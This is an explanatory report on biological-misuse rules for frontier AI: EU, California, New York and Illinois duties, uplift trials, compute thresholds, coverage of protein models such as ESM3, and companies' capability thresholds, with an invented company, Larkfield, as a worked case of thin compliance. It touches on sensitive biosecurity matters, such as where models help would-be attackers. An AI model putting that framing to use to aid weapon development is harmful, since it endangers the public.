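# Reporting and evaluation duties for biological misuse risk from frontier AI, and how compliance can be checked

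## What the rules are meant to prevent, and three meanings of compliance

Biological misuse is the deliberate use of biology to cause harm, for example by making and releasing a pathogen. Since 2023, a growing set of rules has dealt with the possibility that frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, could help people do this who would not have managed it alone. AI companies wrote the first rules for themselves, and legislators in the European Union and three US states have since made much of their content law. In outline, a developer has to test whether its model could give dangerous help and, if so, limit what users can get from it. It also has to publish or file an account of the tests and tell the authorities when something goes seriously wrong.

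California, New York and Illinois all define "catastrophic risk" by a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a comparison of the three states' laws by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Help with a biological weapon is one of several causes the laws list, along with cyberattacks and models that escape human control.

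### What a model can supply, and what it can't

Much of the relevant knowledge is already public, but it is in papers and manuals that specialists wrote for each other. Novices have trouble finding the right ones and seeing what applies to their case. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science on AI risks, points out that novices can find and interpret such material faster with a model than with internet searches alone. They can also ask the model for a plan that covers what to do in which order and what to obtain first.

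A model may also help when laboratory work goes wrong. Much laboratory skill is tacit, meaning that people learn it at the bench and seldom write it down. A user who can describe or photograph a failed experiment may get some of that skill from a model. In one test that the review cites, OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology protocols.

Somebody still has to obtain equipment and regulated materials and carry out long procedures by hand. Some experts argue that these barriers remain serious for novices, and there is experimental support for this view. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience worked in a real laboratory, half of them with access to the leading models at the time. In the group with models, 5.2%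 completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The group with models did better on one task, growing cells in culture (68.8% against 55.3%), though the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

The first pair of numbers is limited evidence because the numbers represent only four and five people. The models are now more than a year old, but the organisers supplied a fully equipped laboratory, which a real attacker would have to find or build.

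No model supplies the intent, either. Making a task easier changes the outcome only where somebody is trying to do it.

### Uplift

The rules and the research both depend on a quantity called uplift, which is how much better a person does at a task with the model than with only the other means available, such as the internet. Suppose 200 people with little training attempt the same laboratory task. Of the 100 who have only the internet, 10 succeed. Of the 100 who also have a model, 15 succeed. The uplift is 5 percentage points, or a factor of 1.5. The 15 successes alone would be a poor measure of the model's effect, because about 10 of them would probably have happened without it.

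Researchers express the same result in different ways, which are easy to confuse. Some use an odds ratio, where the odds are successes divided by failures. In the example, the odds go from 10/90 to 15/85, a ratio of about 1.6. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of novices working on biology problems at a computer, reports a headline odds ratio of 4.16 for the effect of having models. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. That is still a big effect, whereas the result on the full sequence in the physical laboratory was near zero, so an uplift figure should be read as applying only to the task and people studied.

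The uplift a developer measures also depends on what "other means" includes. OpenAI compares its models with the tools that existed in 2021, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A developer that compared the same model with rival chatbots already on the market would find less uplift. California's law at least partly prevents this. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can get in much the same form "from a source other than a foundation model", according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A foundation model is a broad, general-purpose model, so a competitor's chatbot does not count as such a source.

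How much uplift on one task raises the chance of a successful attack depends on the other steps. Suppose an attack needs a sound plan, the right materials and competent bench work, and the chances of achieving these are 20%, 10% and 10%. If the three are independent, an attempt has a 1 in 500 chance of success. A model that triples the chance of a sound plan and does nothing else raises that to 3 in 500. If suppliers refuse to sell the materials, both figures drop to zero. The numbers are made up, and real steps are not independent (whoever plans well probably also orders the right things). But the example shows how two experts can agree about what information a model can provide and disagree about the danger. Intent also matters, because the expected number of successful attacks is this probability multiplied by the number of people who try.

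Researchers cannot measure the whole chain directly because weapons treaties, national security law and the risk of spreading harmful information keep them from running the real task. They instead use harmless stand-ins, such as culturing low-risk bacteria. Developers therefore often make decisions under uncertainty. In 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several of them released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons, although they had not shown that the models would do so.

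### From company promises to law

Companies began publishing safety frameworks, their own written rules for assessing and limiting severe risks, in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish them, and four more joined later. METR counted twelve published frameworks in December 2025. The European Union enacted its AI Act in June 2024 and left the detail for frontier models to a code of practice (CSIS, *Toward a Federal Framework*). California's governor signed the first US law on frontier AI safety on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, and it applies from January 1, 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois's governor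 signed the third state law on July 6, 2026 (Northern Public Radio, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). Its first duties start on January 1, 2027, and the main ones start a year later.

The order of events shaped the laws. CSIS found that the more demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored what companies already did passed. So California's law sets no limit of its own on how much biological help a model may give. It lets large developers choose their own capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stated safeguards. Each large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework that describes how it sets and assesses those thresholds.

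The work follows a fairly fixed order. A developer writes the framework, then tests what each new model can do and whether refusals, filters and monitoring keep users from accessing its dangerous capabilities. The developer describes the tests in a model report, which many companies call a system card, and releases the model. After release, the developer watches for incidents and reports the serious ones. An outside party may check all this, but of the three states only Illinois requires a yearly audit.

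### Filing, conduct and adequacy

When the law requires a developer to follow rules it wrote itself, "the developer complied" can mean three things: that the developer filed or published the required document (filing), that it did what the document said (conduct), or that what it did was enough to support its claim about risk (adequacy). A developer can do well on one and badly on another.

Larkfield, an invented company, publishes a framework on its website in which it promises to run an uplift trial before releasing any new model. The trial compares how often people with and without the model succeed at a harmless laboratory task. If the model raises the success rate by more than 20 percentage points, Larkfield will add strict safeguards. It runs the trial with 24 people, and three of the 12 without the model succeed, compared with four of the 12 with it. Because the gap is 8 points, Larkfield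 releases the model without the extra safeguards. In a model report published the same day, it gives the gap but not the number of participants, and states that the model offers novices no meaningful help with biological work.

On filing, Larkfield passes. The framework and the report are both on the website, and both were there on time.

Whether Larkfield complied in its conduct is arguable. After the trial, its engineers trained the model for another month, partly on scientific problems. The company regards the result as the same model, and a lawyer could defend that reading because the framework never defines "new model". A sceptic would answer that the version on sale was never tested in a trial.

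Larkfield fails on adequacy, and would fail even without the extra month of training. Suppose the model raises the success rate from 20% to 50%, well past the company's own limit. A trial with 12 people in each group would still show an increase below that limit about three times in ten, by chance. Such a trial is too small to support the claim of "no meaningful help", even if everyone at Larkfield believes it.

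California's penalty clause, in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2026), sets fines of up to $1 million per violation for a large developer that fails to publish or transmit a required document, makes a prohibited false or misleading statement, fails to report an incident, or fails to comply with its own framework. It does not list following a weak framework as a violation. Larkfield would most likely be liable, if at all, under the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but that ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. The case would depend on whether it was reasonable for Larkfield to rely on evidence from 24 people.

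Leaving adequacy out is reasonably defensible. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) wrote in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, commissioned by the governor, that AI evaluation lacked rigorous science, and a legislature that fixed a standard of proof in 2025 might well have fixed the wrong one. California's legislators seem to have known that they were leaving this question open. In their findings, they describe the aim as more transparency and add that safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

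Most of the laws and commitments share a set of measures that CSIS calls a minimum common denominator. On what developers do in practice, CSIS cites a 2025 index by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, in which only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism.

### Disclosure and independent verification

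The public knows about Larkfield's trial only through disclosure, which is a developer's own account of its tests and conduct. Independent verification is a check of that account by someone who is outside the developer's control and has access to the underlying evidence. A professor who reads the published report is independent but has no evidence to check it against, while the company's internal reviewers have the evidence but answer to the company. An independent reviewer with access to the evidence would have seen within an hour that the trial had 24 participants and that training continued after it.

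In biology there is a further reason to keep the two apart, which is that full disclosure is undesirable because the details of a good test may be useful to an attacker. California and Illinois let developers redact what they publish to protect public safety, trade secrets and a few other interests. Some redactions will be justified and others will merely suit the developer, and outsiders cannot tell which are which.

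Bommasani and colleagues advised California to "trust but verify", meaning that companies should have to publish information and there should be robust ways to verify their safety claims independently. Legislators have found it easier to require publication than independent verification. Drafts of both the California and New York laws included duties to bring in outside evaluators, but these were removed, in New York's case after fierce opposition. In Europe the industry objected to a similar provision in the code of practice, while the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who helped to lead the drafting, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". California has since added a voluntary scheme of independent verification organisations, described in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney.

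Illinois went further by requiring large developers, from 2028, to hire an outside auditor every year and show that auditor the unredacted versions of what they have published. But under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor mainly assesses whether the developer "has substantially complied" with the law's requirements, which are mostly duties to publish a framework, follow it and report on it. An auditor could find that Larkfield had substantially complied without having to decide whether 24 people were enough.

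## Deciding which developers and models are covered

Whether Larkfield had to produce a framework or a report would depend on how much computation went into its model, the company's revenue, where people use the model, and what kinds of harm it could contribute to. The EU and the three states set these criteria differently, so a developer can have heavy duties in Europe and none in California.

### Training computation

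Legislators wanted a test that developers could apply before training, when nobody can yet measure what a model will be able to do. They chose the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, because developers have to plan and pay for those in advance, and models that took more of them have generally been more capable. The number is a crude proxy for capability because better methods let developers get the same ability from less computation, so over time more capable models fall below any fixed threshold.

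In the EU, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations counts as having "systemic risk", and its provider has to assess and reduce severe risks, including biological ones. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, adds that the European AI Office can grant a waiver. Providers of general-purpose models below 10^25 operations have lighter duties, mainly to keep documentation and share information with regulators. The European Commission's guidelines use 10^23 operations as one sign that a model is general-purpose.

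California, New York and Illinois all set the threshold at more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU's figure. Their count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Some summaries of New York's law also mention a training cost of $100 million. The original RAISE Act included that test, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains, but the amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, omits it.

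The definitions are less clear about companies that build on other developers' models, such as a biotechnology company that downloads an open frontier model and trains it further on biological data. California and New York treat a company as a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, the full amount of computation, so a company that does a little further training on someone else's model most likely has no duties. Illinois words its definition differently, and whether it covers such a company is more open to dispute.

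### A worked example

A common rule of thumb puts training computation at about 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the small pieces that developers split the training data into. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to process the token and about four more to work out how the parameter should change, which gives the factor of 6.

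Say Larkfield's model has 400 billion parameters and learned from 30 trillion tokens of general text:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^25

That total is well over the EU's threshold but under the states' threshold. However, Larkfield trained the model for another month after its uplift trial. If that month added 4 × 10^25 operations, the total is 1.12 × 10^26, and the model is a frontier model under all three state laws. Larkfield can't claim it didn't see this coming, because a company that intends to pass the threshold already counts as a frontier developer.

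ESM3 is a real model, and a very different one. The company EvolutionaryScale trained it on proteins, and it can predict a protein's structure or propose new proteins with properties that the user specifies. Its largest version has 98 billion parameters, and the training data came to 771 billion tokens:

6 × (9.8 × 10^10) × (7.71 × 10^11) ≈ 4.5 × 10^23

The published figure is 1.07 × 10^24, a little over twice as much, which would make sense if the model was trained on some of the data more than once. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) gives that figure for the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters. This looks like a mistake, because the rule gives about 6.5 × 10^21 for a model of that size, some 165 times less. *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe’s AI Law* (Hopkins, 2025) gives roughly 10^24 for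 the large version, which fits much better.

| Model | Training computation | EU AI Act | The three state laws |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Larkfield, before the extra month | 7.2 × 10^25 | Systemic-risk duties | None, unless Larkfield already planned to pass 10^26 |
| Larkfield, after the extra month | 1.12 × 10^26 | Systemic-risk duties | Frontier model; the duties depend on revenue |
| ESM3, 98 billion parameters | About 10^24 | Probably none | None |
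| ESM3, 1.4 billion parameters | About 6.5 × 10^21 | Probably none | None |

An outsider could not do this calculation for most commercial models, because developers often don't disclose parameter and token counts. The state laws don't require developers to include training computation in their public reports. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and must consider whether people other than the developer can verify who is covered.

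### Revenue

In the three states, a frontier developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The EU's systemic-risk duties have no revenue test.

A developer's duties depend on whether it counts as large. Every frontier developer has to publish a short transparency report with each new model, giving details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. It also has to report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only a large developer has to publish and follow a safety framework, and summarise its risk assessments and their results in the transparency report. So if Larkfield took in $450 million last year, it would not count as large, and its report could leave out whether anyone had tested the model for biological misuse.

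The revenue test is meant to spare small companies the expense of evaluations, but revenue is a poor guide to danger and not a very good guide to resources. A young company can raise billions from investors, spend them on a frontier model, and have almost no sales in the year before release. A laboratory owned by a large technology group can meet the threshold with little revenue of its own, because the group's revenue counts towards the total.

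California's legislators acknowledged in their findings, as reproduced by AGORA, that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

New York and Illinois will also require large developers to file a statement identifying the company, its main owners and its contacts. Developers must renew the statement every two years in New York and every year in Illinois. The Illinois General Assembly added a public list of the developers that have filed, which should at least make it easy to spot any that haven't.

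### Place

New York's law covers any frontier model that a company builds, offers or runs at least partly in the state. Illinois uses nearly the same test for its filing requirement. California defines frontier models and frontier developers without reference to location. The EU's duties apply to models that a provider makes available in the EU, wherever it trained them.

These differences hardly matter for a chatbot that anyone can open in a browser. Larkfield could avoid New York's law only by keeping New Yorkers off its service and doing no development in the state. New York exempts its own accredited colleges and universities while they are doing academic research on AI models.

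Under the state laws, "deploying" a model means making it available to a third party, but access given mainly for evaluation doesn't count. Larkfield could therefore send an unreleased model to outside testers without triggering a transparency report. Even if a large developer keeps a model in-house, it must assess the catastrophic risks of using the model internally and send summaries to the state.

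### What counts as biological harm

The three state laws define catastrophic risk in the same words, apart from trivial differences. The risk must be foreseeable and material, the harm must reach 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and the model must "materially contribute" to that harm. For biology, the model must do this by "providing expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of a weapon.

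None of the laws defines "expert-level". The natural reading is help as good as an expert would give. That fits a model that can solve a problem that a trained virologist is stuck on. It fits less well with a model that helps a beginner get past basic mistakes. The second kind of help is closer to what uplift trials with novices measure, and an attacker might gain more from it. A developer that wanted to read the definition narrowly could say that its model gives only student-level help, even if it helps many people.

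The other weakness is the exclusion for information that people can already get elsewhere "in a substantially similar form". An analysis by the California State Assembly shows that this exclusion was added by amendment, along with exemptions for lost share value and for lawful activity of the federal government. New York and Illinois copied the exclusion.

How much the exclusion removes depends on what "form" means, which the text does not settle. A developer could argue that an answer is excluded if every sentence in it appears in some paper or manual. The other reading compares the whole answer with what is already published. On that reading, a plan that draws on forty papers and fits the user's own equipment is not excluded, because it did not exist until the model wrote it, and neither is advice about why one particular experiment failed. This second reading seems closer to ordinary English,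 and it matches the research on what models add.

The EU defines systemic risk as foreseeable negative effects on things like public health, safety and public security that arise from a model's "high-impact capabilities", and it sets no casualty figure. The code of practice requires every signatory to assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Hopkins notes that the code covers accidents as well as attacks. The state definitions cover only help with a weapon, so they would be hard to apply to a model that contributed to a laboratory accident.

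### The dispute over specialised biological models

There is little room to argue that the state laws cover ESM3 and similar models. Training the large version of ESM3 took about a hundredth of the computation needed for coverage, and the laws require a "foundation model" to be trained on a broad data set and designed for general output. Coverage is disputed in Europe because the AI Act was clearly written with biology in mind. A recital (one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) mentions lower barriers to weapons development, and an annex lists biological sequences among the types of input and output that the Commission can consider when deciding whether a model poses systemic risk.

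All of this applies only to general-purpose models. To qualify under the Act, a model must have "significant generality" and be competent at "a wide range of distinct tasks", but the Act defines neither phrase. The Commission's guidelines supply a test oriented towards language models. It covers models that were trained with more than 10^23 operations and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The guidelines' examples of models that don't qualify include ones for chess, weather and physical systems.

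Hopkins, who works on health security policy at Johns Hopkins University, proposes two ways the Commission could count ESM3 as a general model. It could accept protein sequences as a language, since the guidelines don't specify human language. Or it could use the clause covering models that miss the test but "exceptionally" show significant generality. That clause could apply because ESM3 can generate sequences, predict structures and annotate functions with little retraining. Qureshi and colleagues also cite a recital saying that models should count as general if they have at least a billion parameters and were trained on a large amount of data with self-supervision. Even the smallest version of ESM3 has more than a billion parameters.

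Chatbots mostly increase the number of people who could attempt an attack, whereas specialised biological models could make the worst attacks worse. Several of these specialised models are free to download, so their developers can't withdraw them or monitor their use. Qureshi and colleagues assessed seven steps from intention to attack and judged that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They describe these ratings as subjective and took no measurements.

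One argument against covering ESM3 is that the guidelines single out language because it lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason, adding that "no other modality confers such a wide range of capabilities". Qureshi and colleagues, who want ESM3 covered, concede that this remark probably isn't about proteins. ESM3 performs varied tasks, but all of them involve proteins. Researchers also disagree about the danger, and a 2025 paper by Peppin and colleagues, which Qureshi and colleagues cite, considers current biological tools unlikely to add much to real-world risk. Critics also worry that coverage would burden useful research. Hopkins replies that the strictest duties would apply only to the most powerful models and that the Act exempts models developed solely for science, though a commercial model such as the large ESM3 would not qualify for that exemption.

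Neither paper addresses a further difficulty with the computation figures. If training the small, downloadable ESM3 took around 6.5 × 10^21 operations, it falls below the 10^23 threshold however the Commission interprets "language". Hopkins's first route would then cover the large version, which users can access only through an interface with safety filters, but not the small one, which anybody can copy. Only the "exceptionally" clause could cover the small version.

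Even if ESM3 counted as general-purpose, it would be below the 10^25 threshold, so the Commission would have to use its power to designate it individually as a systemic risk. On the current wording, the lawyers who say ESM3 is outside the rules have the better argument, so the case for covering it is a case for changing the rules. The Commission could rewrite its guidelines without new legislation, although only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. Qureshi and colleagues also suggest amending the Act so that the Commission could designate a model for its dangerous capabilities whether or not it is general-purpose. That would be slower, but it would address the actual risk, because what a model can do with a pathogen has little to do with how many other subjects it covers.

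The rules may still cover some of this risk when a general model is involved. If Larkfield's chatbot helped a novice operate ESM3, the state laws would exclude the resulting harm only if the chatbot "did not materially contribute" to it.

### The US federal position

As of early December 2026, no federal statute requires developers to submit frontier models for biological testing or to publish a safety framework. A June executive order asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, 2026). Compliance is voluntary, and the order gives officials no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026).

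The testing framework that the White House completed in August also seems to have little to do with biology. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as a test of hacking ability. Outsiders can't check whether it covers anything else, because the White House had still not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

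None of several proposals in Congress had become law by early December. A bipartisan House draft in June from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026) would override state laws on AI development for three years. In exchange, it would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Another House bill, the FRONTIER Act, was before Congress by July, when *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) described it as a possible first comprehensive federal framework.

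A Senate draft in September went furthest. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), it would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. None of the three state laws lets an official stop a release because a model is too dangerous, so the draft would replace disclosure rules with stronger powers. Overriding those laws without adding such powers would leave the country with fewer binding duties than it has now.

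President Trump has also tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, but an executive order cannot by itself repeal a state statute. Some states can accept compliance with a federal standard in place of their own rules. California and New York can do this for incident reporting if the federal standard is equivalent. Illinois can do it for its whole act, but only if the federal standard also requires independent audits.

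### The United Kingdom, China and South Korea

The United Kingdom has no frontier AI statute in force. Its AI Security Institute tests models for dangerous capabilities, including biological ones, by agreement with the developers.

China requires providers of public generative AI services that could influence public opinion to complete a security assessment and register their algorithms. The rules have no computation threshold and are mostly about content. A government-backed safety framework from 2025 discusses misuse for biological weapons but isn't binding.

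South Korea's rule on which models are covered is closer to those of the American states. Its AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations to identify and reduce risks throughout the model's life and report the results to the science ministry.

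## Writing the safety framework and setting biological thresholds

A developer covered by the rules must first write a safety framework. For biology, the most important part is usually the sentence or two defining the capability threshold. That definition determines what the developer must test for and when it must add safeguards. Since January 2026, it has also determined part of what California's attorney general can sue a large developer over.

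### Required contents

California's SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe how the company "approaches" each of ten subjects, according to the text that AGORA reproduces. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out the European list, which applies to companies that choose the code to show that they comply with the AI Act.

| Subject | California: the framework must describe | EU code: the company must |
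| --- | --- | --- |
| Thresholds | How the company defines and assesses them | Define measurable tiers based on capability, including at least one that the model has not reached |
| Safeguards | How it applies them in response to assessments | Describe what each tier would call for |
| Decision to go ahead | How it reviews assessments and safeguards before release or extensive internal use | Go ahead only if the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin |
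| Outsiders | How it uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards | Describe whether and how outside input, including from governments, affects decisions |
| Responsibility | Its internal governance | Say who is responsible for assessing and reducing risk |
| Standards | How it incorporates official standards and industry best practice | Keep the framework "state-of-the-art" |
| Updates | What triggers them, and when a changed model needs a new report | Describe the update process |
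| Security, incidents, internal use | How it protects unreleased models, handles incidents and manages the risks of using models in-house | Describe its security measures; other parts of the code deal with incidents |
| Tests during development | Nothing specific | State and justify the points that trigger lighter tests |
| Forecasts | Nothing | Estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far |

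California specifies only the subjects a framework must cover, so a company could set its biological threshold absurdly high and still meet the requirement to describe how it defines thresholds. The item on updates is more demanding because the framework must explain how the company decides that a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report. Larkfield's framework never defined "new model", so Larkfield may have failed the filing requirement after all, if it was large enough for the duty to apply.

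The EU code also requires companies to define their thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk as tiers. It allows other criteria for some risks, but not for the four it names, which include CBRN. The company must also justify its claim that staying within the tiers keeps the risk acceptable. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) points out that companies still decide how to define each tier and which safeguards go with it. The document is a template for developers, marked to show which passages derive from the EU rules and which from SB 53. METR does not believe the template would reduce risks to acceptable levels, yet a company could fill it in and have a framework that covers the required subjects.

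A company publishes its California framework on its website, with redactions where the law allows them. It sends the AI Office an unredacted copy of its European framework within five business days of approving it, and publishes a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

### Five companies' thresholds

OpenAI has two current documents, with almost the same wording for the biological thresholds. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is its voluntary policy. OpenAI names the *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) as its framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of its framework under the EU code. For the other four companies, the table follows the texts that METR compared in December 2025, though Anthropic appears to have replaced its version since then.

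| Threshold | What the model can do | Who gets the help | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, High | Give meaningful help with creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Safeguards against misuse before release, and stronger security |
| OpenAI, Critical | Enable a highly dangerous novel threat, or carry out the whole process of making a regulated or novel one without human intervention | Experts in the first case; nobody in the second | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified good enough safeguards |
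| Anthropic, CBRN-3 | Significantly help people to create or obtain weapons and deploy them | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Upgraded security and deployment safeguards |
| Anthropic, CBRN-4 | Substantially improve weapons development | State programmes with moderate resources and expert teams | A further upgrade |
| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 | Add to the expected harm at severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI | Actors with low to medium resources | Security and deployment safeguards |
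| Microsoft, High | Give meaningful uplift in developing and delivering a threat | Medium-skilled people for known threats, PhD-level experts for novel ones | Safeguards matched to the level |
| Microsoft, Critical | Significantly lower the barriers to a known threat, or give meaningful uplift towards a highly dangerous novel one | Low-skilled people for the first, experts for the second | Safeguards matched to the level |
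| Meta, critical | "Uniquely enable" one of several attack scenarios | Small groups with low or moderate skill, or well-resourced experts, depending on the scenario | An end to development if Meta can't reduce the risk |

All five companies also state conditions for halting a release or the development of a model. Amazon and xAI do this only for releases.

The labels are not comparable across companies. OpenAI's "novice" has a basic relevant technical background. Anthropic's example of such a background is an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, and Microsoft would call the same graduate medium-skilled. A model that let that graduate make and deliver a known agent would cross the thresholds for OpenAI's High, Anthropic's CBRN-3 and Microsoft's High. Microsoft's Critical level partly covers help to people who know less.

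The thresholds also differ in how much of an attack the model must help with. OpenAI's High threshold requires only help with making a threat, while Anthropic's includes deploying it and Microsoft's includes delivering it. A model that gave excellent laboratory advice and no other help would therefore reach OpenAI's threshold but arguably not the other two.

OpenAI also uses the same tiers, with the same biological thresholds, for two very different amounts of harm. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The newer Frontier Governance Framework uses the statute's figures of 50 people and $1 billion, but it refers to "fatalities", while the statute also counts serious injuries.

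### The choices behind the wording

A threshold about novices deals mainly with how many people could attempt an attack. At the High level, OpenAI says it is worried about more frequent attacks by non-state groups using known agents. At the Critical level, it is worried about a new agent that could kill millions while society has few defences. It is sensible to start with novices because there are so many of them and they are easier to recruit for a trial. But an expert may need only a little help, and a test with novices could miss it.

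OpenAI's two thresholds also leave a gap, because a model that made trained virologists much faster at producing a known agent would reach neither. Microsoft has a Medium level for this case, and one of Meta's scenarios describes a skilled, well-resourced group producing an agent with effects similar to those of known agents.

The word "novices" in OpenAI's High threshold is also vague about quantity. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or 100% of them. Among a million people with the right background and access to the model, that is the difference between 100 people and all of them. At 0.01%, a trial would need about 10,000 participants to expect a single success, and the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues had 153. No uplift trial of a realistic size could therefore show that a model was below the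 threshold if it were set at 0.01%.

Tests are easier to write for known agents, because specialists already know the correct answers. Some known agents also have vaccines or treatments. For a novel agent, there are no established answers to test against and there may be no treatment, so the case for a separate, stricter threshold is strong, but it is hard to tell when a model has reached it. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI on a test of how much of a simulated laboratory project, with harmless organisms, a model could complete by itself. The test bears directly on the second half of the Critical threshold, but OpenAI wrote that it did not yet have an "indicative threshold" for it, meaning a score set in advance as a warning sign.

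Companies also have to choose between measuring what the model can do and measuring what it adds. The second half of OpenAI's Critical threshold is absolute, based on whether the model can run the whole process. An absolute threshold needs no comparison group and doesn't move when the internet gets better, but a model could reach it without making anyone more dangerous. Measuring what the model adds, or uplift, avoids that problem but depends on the baseline. Google DeepMind's baseline, a world without generative AI, excludes rival chatbots just as OpenAI's does. Meta's "uniquely" is less clear. It could refer to frontier AI in general, or it could mean that this particular model must be the only way to carry out the attack. The second reading, unlike the first, would exempt two equally dangerous models from different companies, because each could be used in place of the other.

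Most companies let people weigh the evidence instead of tying the decision to a score. Before release, OpenAI runs automated tests with indicative thresholds and sends the results to its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of its own leaders. The committee can call for deeper study, and it uses what OpenAI calls "holistic judgment" to decide what to recommend. Microsoft says qualitative thresholds give it flexibility while the science is still developing. In METR's comparison, xAI and the coding company Magic rely much more on benchmark scores.

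A fixed score lets outsiders see whether the developer crossed it, and is harder to reinterpret after an inconvenient result. But the score measures only a proxy for the real danger, and the proxy may be a poor one. Larkfield set a fixed limit of 20 percentage points and still learned almost nothing, because it hadn't fixed the number of participants. A committee using its judgement can allow for a flaw like that, but it can also explain away a result the company doesn't like, and readers of the final decision would struggle to tell which it had done. The best arrangement is probably a score that triggers safeguards unless the committee gives written reasons not to apply them.

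The last choice is what to do while it is unclear whether a model has reached a threshold. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a web browser and a computer terminal, it switched on the High safeguards for biology without "definitive evidence" that the model had reached the threshold. The reason to act early is that a good trial takes months and a mistake could be irreversible. The drawback is that biologists may get refusals for legitimate questions. A company that always acts as though its model were dangerous also has less reason to find out whether it is, which leaves little evidence for later decisions about relaxing or strengthening the safeguards.

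The EU code requires a safety margin that allows for the possibility that tests missed some of what the model can do, that the model will later improve, and that users will get around the safeguards. Samwald and colleagues give no figure for the margin.

### How a promise becomes binding

Before 2026, a company that ignored its own framework mostly risked harm to its reputation. Under SB 53, a large company breaks the law if it promises an uplift trial before every release and then skips one. Only the attorney general can sue, and the suit doesn't require proof that anyone was hurt or that the trial would have found a problem. The law also protects staff who work on these risks from retaliation if they report a breach to the attorney general.

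The law therefore turns whatever the company wrote into a duty. The obvious objection is that this rewards companies for promising very little, since a firm promise can only create liability and a statement that the company "may" do something can't be broken. A cautious lawyer would tell Larkfield to replace the 20-point limit with a statement that it considers a range of evidence.

OpenAI's two documents give this objection some support. In the voluntary one, OpenAI says it will halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. The legal document calls the same level for biology Tier 3 but attaches no particular safeguards to it, only a general rule that OpenAI won't deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. On outside evaluation, the voluntary document says OpenAI "will" work with third parties if it thinks a release warrants it and suitable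 testers are available, while the legal document says it "may" seek input from external experts.

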